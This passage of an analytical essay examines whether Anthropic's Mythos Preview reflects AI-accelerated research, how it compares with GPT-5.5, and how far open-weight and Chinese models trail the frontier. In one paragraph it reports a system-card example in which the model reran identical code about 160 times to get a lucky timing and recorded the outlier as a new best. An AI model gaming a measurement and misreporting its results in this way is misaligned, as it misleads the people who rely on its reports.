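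Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a smaller estimate of the jump, about six months of progress in two months. It uses a later edition of the AECI, in which Anthropic had corrected a scaling error. Anthropic had originally given the reference score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That distorted the scores, but a change of scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so it can't explain the ratio between them.

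In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, responded to the alarm that followed METR's result. He argued that success half the time is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that Mythos Preview was not far off the trend on the broader ECI. For the last point, he cited a graph by Ramez Naam that converts Anthropic's scores to the public scale.

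Independent estimates support Marcus on the ECI. *How good is Mythos?* ran Epoch AI's published code on the benchmark results in the system card and got a score of 160.4. Replacing one faulty coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the score to 161.5. Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 159.5 that day, so the model was one or two months ahead of trend, though the margin of error includes no lead at all.

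The eight-month reading compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own earlier models, while Marcus's reply compares it with the best models from any lab, most of which came from OpenAI, so both can be partly right. In February, Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the frontier's trend line. Two months later, Mythos Preview was 1 to 2 points above it. Anthropic had gained 5 to 6.5 points, or roughly five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, but more than a third of that gain was catching up to the frontier.

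Some of the gain may also come from memorised answers. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had found in February that at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's problems were faulty. To score that high, the model must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, some of which reject correct solutions. Anthropic denied that memorisation was the main reason for the model's improvement on such tests. Memorisation may also affect the replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's detector estimated a median 42 per cent chance that solutions to its problems had been memorised. Without SWE-bench Pro, the higher ECI estimate would fall by 0.9 points.

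### What Anthropic gave as the cause

The jump counts as lead amplification only if AI produced it, and Anthropic said that it did not. The system card says the gains that Anthropic could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people responsible told Anthropic in interviews that the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

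An example in the system card shows why staff were not ready to hand over their research to the model. A user asked it to make a program run faster. Once it stopped finding real improvements, it ran about 160 more experiments. Most of them reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and the model recorded one such outlier as a new best.

Outsiders can't check the explanation, because Anthropic kept the research advance secret and gave further details only to external reviewers. The company also had a reason to prefer this explanation. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one, which would have been crossed if AI had doubled the pace of progress.

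Still, both the timing and the size of the jump support Anthropic. Staff had a working version of Mythos Preview 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, so even if they had used Opus 4.6 internally for some weeks before that, older models must have assisted with much of the work. Todd reports that in February the median Anthropic researcher claimed to be twice as productive with Opus 4.6. He also estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in staff productivity makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. By that estimate, even if productivity had really doubled, the lab would have progressed about 1.3 times as fast. It would have made about 2.6 months of progress in two months, well short of the five to eight that the various measurements suggest.

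Todd thinks the most likely explanations are a fluke, catching up, or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A lab can't make its models five times larger every few months, so this part of the gain would not repeat. Todd thinks it less likely that models had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, or that AI had made the researchers much faster.

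As the system card points out, any contribution Mythos Preview made to research could appear only in later models. METR's finding of a faster pace at Anthropic in the autumn therefore doesn't contradict the company's account of the spring.

### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The Pro version scores 161.7 on the public ECI in Epoch AI's September table, slightly above both estimates for Mythos Preview, so by this measure OpenAI caught up in about two weeks.

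That figure is uncertain because the estimates for Mythos Preview date from May, and Epoch AI later raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score relative to some other models. If GPT-5.5 Pro was really a point or two weaker, the first OpenAI model to match the higher estimate would be GPT-6 Astra, in September, almost five months after the announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol, with 161.1 points in July, falls between the two estimates.

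Direct comparisons on shared tests also gave mixed results. *How good is Mythos?* reports the first pair of results on AISI's network, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the later pair.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first results | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, later results with a newer Mythos checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
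| Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (varied work at a command line) | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 86.9% | 90.1% (Pro version) |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the early results as a tie. The newer checkpoint did better, but ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least three successes in roughly 30% of such comparisons.

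Epoch AI attributes much of the disagreement to there being two versions of the model. An early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably stronger. The models also scored near the maximum on several of the first shared tests, which hid the difference. Epoch AI added newer, harder tests and built an index for cyber skills alone, based mostly on tests of turning a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval, 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

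On that trend, models would reach GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November, so OpenAI was about three and a half months of normal progress behind. If its next models stayed three months ahead of the trend, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview in about August. This projection suggests a lead of around four months in this one skill, compared with a few weeks in general capability.

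The lead was also narrower than a lead in hacking as a whole. Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws, but it is unclear how much better it was at finding them. Glasswing partners reported far more serious flaws than usual that spring, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked open-source tool, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

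Mythos Preview's advantage for research shrinks further when cost is included, because it cost four to five times as much per token as GPT-5.5. On the same budget, OpenAI's researchers could have made several attempts with GPT-5.5 for each one Anthropic's researchers made with Mythos Preview, at least if the prices reflect the labs' own costs.

A general lead of a few weeks fits shared acceleration better than lead amplification. Training and testing a large model takes months, so OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in 16 days. The two labs must have reached similar levels separately and at nearly the same time. AISI had a similar interpretation. According to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, AISI thought Mythos Preview was probably a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, coding and working independently, rather than "a breakthrough specific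 to one model". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that both models substantially exceeded its earlier trends. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It could not tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend.

### What the public scores missed

A lab's researchers may use an internal model for months before it affects the lab's public scores, so public comparisons can be wrong about which lab leads. On 22 April, the day before GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI's best released model was 2.6 points ahead of Anthropic's best released model but 2 to 3 points behind the unreleased Mythos Preview.

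When a lab holds back a model and later releases a comparable one, its progress looks sudden on a public chart. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored 157.7. Anthropic (2026) stated in the model's system card that it did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, released 12 days later, scored 162.5. Anthropic appeared to gain almost 5 points in those 12 days, although it had made most of that gain by early April.

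Including Mythos Preview also changes the estimate of Anthropic's pace. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, Anthropic gained 22.4 points a year. If the period ends with Mythos Preview instead, the rate is between 26 and 28, close to the 29 that METR later calculated from internal scores. Anthropic then appears to have gained only 1 or 2 points in the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. This looks more like a single jump than a lasting doubling of speed, though Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score.

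Withholding the model also let Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview for 105 days before rivals could buy anything comparable from Anthropic, but the benefit is probably small. In the earlier example based on METR's trial of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, the better model made a whole lab about 5 per cent faster. Over 105 days, that adds about 0.2 points, far too little to show up in any index. Even an advantage five times as large would add only about 1 point.

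### Did rivals hold back models too?

OpenAI almost certainly had an internal version of GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, since it released the finished model 16 days later. The comparison for 22 April therefore compares Anthropic's internal model with an OpenAI model that OpenAI had probably already surpassed. GPT-5.5 came out 58 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, but the lag in first internal use was shorter if OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.5 before its release.

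Other labs had internal models as well. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. METR reported these findings for the companies as a group, so they don't show which lab was ahead or whether Google or Meta had anything as good as Mythos Preview.

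Staff at the labs may know more, but they also have reasons to present restricted models in a particular way. According to Developments Today, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised "fear-based marketing" around such releases. Neither he nor Anthropic was a neutral judge, since a model that only a small group can test makes its developer look further ahead in a way that rivals cannot easily disprove.

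Unreleased models mainly hide the most recent gaps between labs. Anthropic's hidden progress of February 2026 was publicly known by April, and a similar model was on sale by June. If a lab secretly built a large lead in 2025, that lead should have been visible in its releases by autumn 2026, unless the lab deliberately held back its best models for a year or more. A lead that began in summer 2026 might not be visible yet.

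## Open-weight and Chinese models behind the frontier

The leading American labs have similar resources, so a small advantage from AI-assisted research is hard to detect among them. Lead amplification should be easier to see when those labs are compared with developers that have far fewer chips and weaker AI of their own. Most of these developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Almost all the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI (GLM). In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

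### Three months, four or six

Epoch AI has measured the lag of open-weight models on the ECI twice. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months and the gap was around 7 points. From January to late May 2026, the lag was four months and the gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening.

For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. A model can therefore count as having caught up even if it is probably worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the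 higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The lag for Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points, depends heavily on the rule used. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which makes the lag five months. GPT-5.2 Pro scored only 2.6 points more than Kimi K2.6. If those two count as level under the looser rule, the lag is measured from the next record, on 5 February 2026, and falls to 2.4 months. The looser rule also gives shorter lags when scores are less certain, because it is then harder to show that the closed model is better.

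The next table shows the lag for each open-weight record since May 2025 under the stricter rule, using Epoch AI's May 2026 scores. The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model with at least the same score and the release of the open-weight model.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o1 | 5.3 months |
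| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |

The average lag is 5.4 months for the three 2025 models and 6.2 months for the three 2026 models. That increase is much smaller than the differences between individual releases. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were released 13 days apart and their scores differ by 1.7 points, yet their lags differ by three months. The increase in Epoch AI's figure from three months to four is also too small to distinguish from this variation, especially since the 2026 average is based on only a few releases.

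The gap in points is just as unsteady. It was 6.0 points when Kimi K2.5 came out, grew to 9.5 by 6 April, and fell to 6.1 two weeks later. The earlier average of 7 points lies at the edge of the 2026 interval, so the evidence for a wider gap in points is weak too.

Open-weight developers trailed the frontier by about seven months in both periods, so the extra point, if it is real, comes from faster progress across the whole field. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by 15 after that, which averages roughly 12 a year over the first period. At that pace, 7 points take seven months. Since September 2024, Epoch AI has measured 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take just under seven months.

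### The American lead over China

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, which was more than eight months old.

China's lag of seven months is longer than the three or four months for open-weight models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI treats two models in the Chinese series as equal only if they score within 1 point of each other, usually a stricter test than the 5 per cent rule. The rest arises because the open-weight average includes American models that were ahead of the Chinese ones. Until 2025, the open-weight models that people compared with the frontier were mostly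 Meta's.

Stanford HAI's AI Index put the American lead on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. On a rating near 1,500, that is about 40 points, which means voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage itself means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Stanford HAI also found that the gap between open and closed models reopened in 2025. Chat votes are, however, a poor guide to research ability.

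### Longer lags on private tests

Developers can train models for public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, but this is harder when the questions are secret. *How far behind are open models*, by the developers of WeirdML, measured how long open-weight models took to reach score thresholds on 17 benchmarks after a closed model first did. The thresholds were usually 5 percentage points apart. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

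The longer figure could be too high. People who run private tests often avoid the Chinese developers' own servers, and the models sometimes perform slightly worse on other hosts. The first model to cross a threshold also tends to have had a lucky result, so a benchmark that tests more closed models than open ones favours the closed ones. However, closed labs have more customers and more varied data, so WeirdML suggests that the gap is even wider in real work than on private tests.

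Their results are the best evidence that the lag has grown. On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. But any lag measured from its lowest point will show growth, and this low point came just after a competitor had copied the leaders' newest method.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the opposite trend in hacking skills. Internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown lags of 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

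Opus 4.5 and 4.6 predate the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April. AISI therefore warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A model four months behind can still be much less capable if the leading models have just improved a lot.

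The same thing happened on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then, so the closed labs had gained 9 points in little more than three months.

The size of the gap depends as much on which skill is tested as on which rule is used. Inc. Russia reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in overall capability. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was only five months behind. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time.

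### Measurements since September 2026

Epoch AI has not repeated its general measurement since May, but two narrower results show longer lags. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, published on 23 September, and one of six to seven months in hacking, published on 16 October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in the hacking comparison. The hacking lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer.

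Bloomberg Intelligence instead reported that the gap had narrowed sharply. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. But the scores were 81.1 and 83.4, and percentage gaps of this kind shrink as models approach the maximum score. DeepSeek's model missed about 14 per cent more points than the American one. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

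By November, Chinese models appeared further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. This 18-point gap is twice the one in June, but part of the increase comes from benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had since added to the index, on which Chinese models did somewhat worse.

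Tom's Hardware also says that the lag of Chinese models could reach nine months, a forecast based on tighter controls on chips and distillation. Mozilla's September estimate was three to six months. Tom's Hardware cites Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months as a gap in general intelligence, but Epoch AI measured only hacking.

The autumn results therefore don't establish a trend. Most of the growth in agent use at OpenAI came after May, so the one repeated measurement of general capability ends too early to cover the period when amplification was most likely.

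### Why the followers neither catch up nor drop out

A steady lag needs explaining when the leader has ten times as much compute. If two labs have equally productive staff, tenfold compute makes the leader's research about 2.8 times as fast, by Greenblatt's rough formula. If the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower's own research would add only 5, and the gap would widen by 9 points a year. The actual gap was around 7 points in the first period and 8 in the second.

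Something must be helping the followers. For the gap to settle at 8 points, spillovers would have to close about 9 per cent of it each month, which is close to the rate in Gan's scenario. If AI then doubled the leader's speed without helping the follower, the gap would grow from 8 points to about 16 within a year. These figures are rough, but such a widening should become visible quite quickly.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, expected them to fall further behind than they have. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes a steady lag of about six months, and he thinks a lag of six to nine months is by far the most likely in the future. Each new open-weight model brings claims that the gap is closing, and then the closed labs move ahead again. He suggests that capability may rise so slowly with compute that even a large advantage in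 resources leads to only a modest advantage in performance.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, see a cycle instead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a frontier lab finds a new method and jumps ahead. Other labs then work out the method, copy it and close the gap.

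Cloutier and colleagues timed these cycles by combining the main benchmarks of each era into one score. OpenAI started the reasoning era with o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's updated R1 reached the same score 8.5 months later. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catching up takes about half as long in each new era.

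That conclusion rests on three eras and depends on which model starts each one. On their own tests, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5, and an open-weight model took six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 counts as the start of the agent era, the catch-up time fell by about 30 per cent rather than by half. The method also measures only the time until a follower matches the era's first model, even if the leaders have since released better ones. Catching up can therefore take less time by this measure even though the WeirdML developers find a growing lag. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the combined benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

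The cycle explains the timing of the changes fairly well. The lag was smallest just after DeepSeek copied reasoning models, and grew as closed labs moved on to agents. This could happen without any lab using AI to do research. If AI-assisted research were the main reason the lag grew, followers would keep losing ground even after they learned to train good agents. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 did catch up with the first good agents, which is evidence for the cycle, but it will take more releases to see whether they can keep up with later ones.

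Another explanation, from Epoch AI's essay, is that the lag has stayed fairly constant because the difference in total compute has, though the essay's author holds this view only weakly. He expects American data-centre construction and export controls to make a narrowing unlikely for two or three years. In April 2026, he thought the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. He wrote that within a few years they could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

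The American labs' release schedules also affect the measured lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese labs keep improving their models during the months that American labs spend on testing before release, and that this is probably the largest reason they stay near the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are nothing new, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training before releasing it. Longer delays would hide a growing lag, so a test of amplification has to check whether the delays grew.

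### How advances reach the followers

Spillovers narrow the gap only if they help followers more than leaders. The routes differ a good deal in this respect.

**Publication** helps both the frontier labs and the labs behind them. Chinese labs build openly on one another's work, which Lambert considers a large advantage over Silicon Valley, where researchers share secrets with friends after work. But frontier labs can read the same papers and download the same models. GRPO, a training method DeepSeek published, is as available to OpenAI as to Alibaba. Publication therefore speeds up the whole field and probably does less to narrow the gap.

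**Hiring** probably favours the leaders. Epoch AI puts typical pay for a junior research scientist at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people leave frontier labs for poorer ones and take their knowledge with them, as when OpenAI staff joined Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction.

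**Imitation** works even when the leader keeps its methods secret, because a release shows that something is possible. In biology, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. Their version scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, against the original's 90. The best example in language models is R1, which crossed several of the same thresholds as o1-preview 4.3 months later. According to hearsay reported in Epoch AI's essay, Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

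Copying still takes time and chips. A follower that understood a new method the day it was released might need another three months for a training run. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy the leaders' results.

**Training on a leader's outputs**, known as distillation, is the route most likely to favour followers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. It attributed at least 10 million exchanges to MiniMax, which Epoch AI estimates at perhaps 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models. The best of these scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition and the smallest scored 29, compared with 80 for R1. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation gives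 followers several times as much capability per unit of compute, but not enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

Distillation may matter less than Anthropic's accusation suggests. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on them, and several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Distilled models can also look better on benchmarks than they are in general use. Lambert points out that models now learn more from their own attempts at tasks, through reinforcement learning, than from a stronger model's answers.

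If Chinese models fell behind in 2027, the wider gap would be difficult to attribute to any one cause. It might mean that distillation had mattered a great deal, since Anthropic announced stronger defences against it in October 2026 and closed labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning. But the United States has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. American labs also gave more research to agents over the same period.

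Chinese developers also use American coding tools in their research, as Anthropic noted in its policy paper. This gives them some of the speed-up that the leading labs get and helps keep the gap small.
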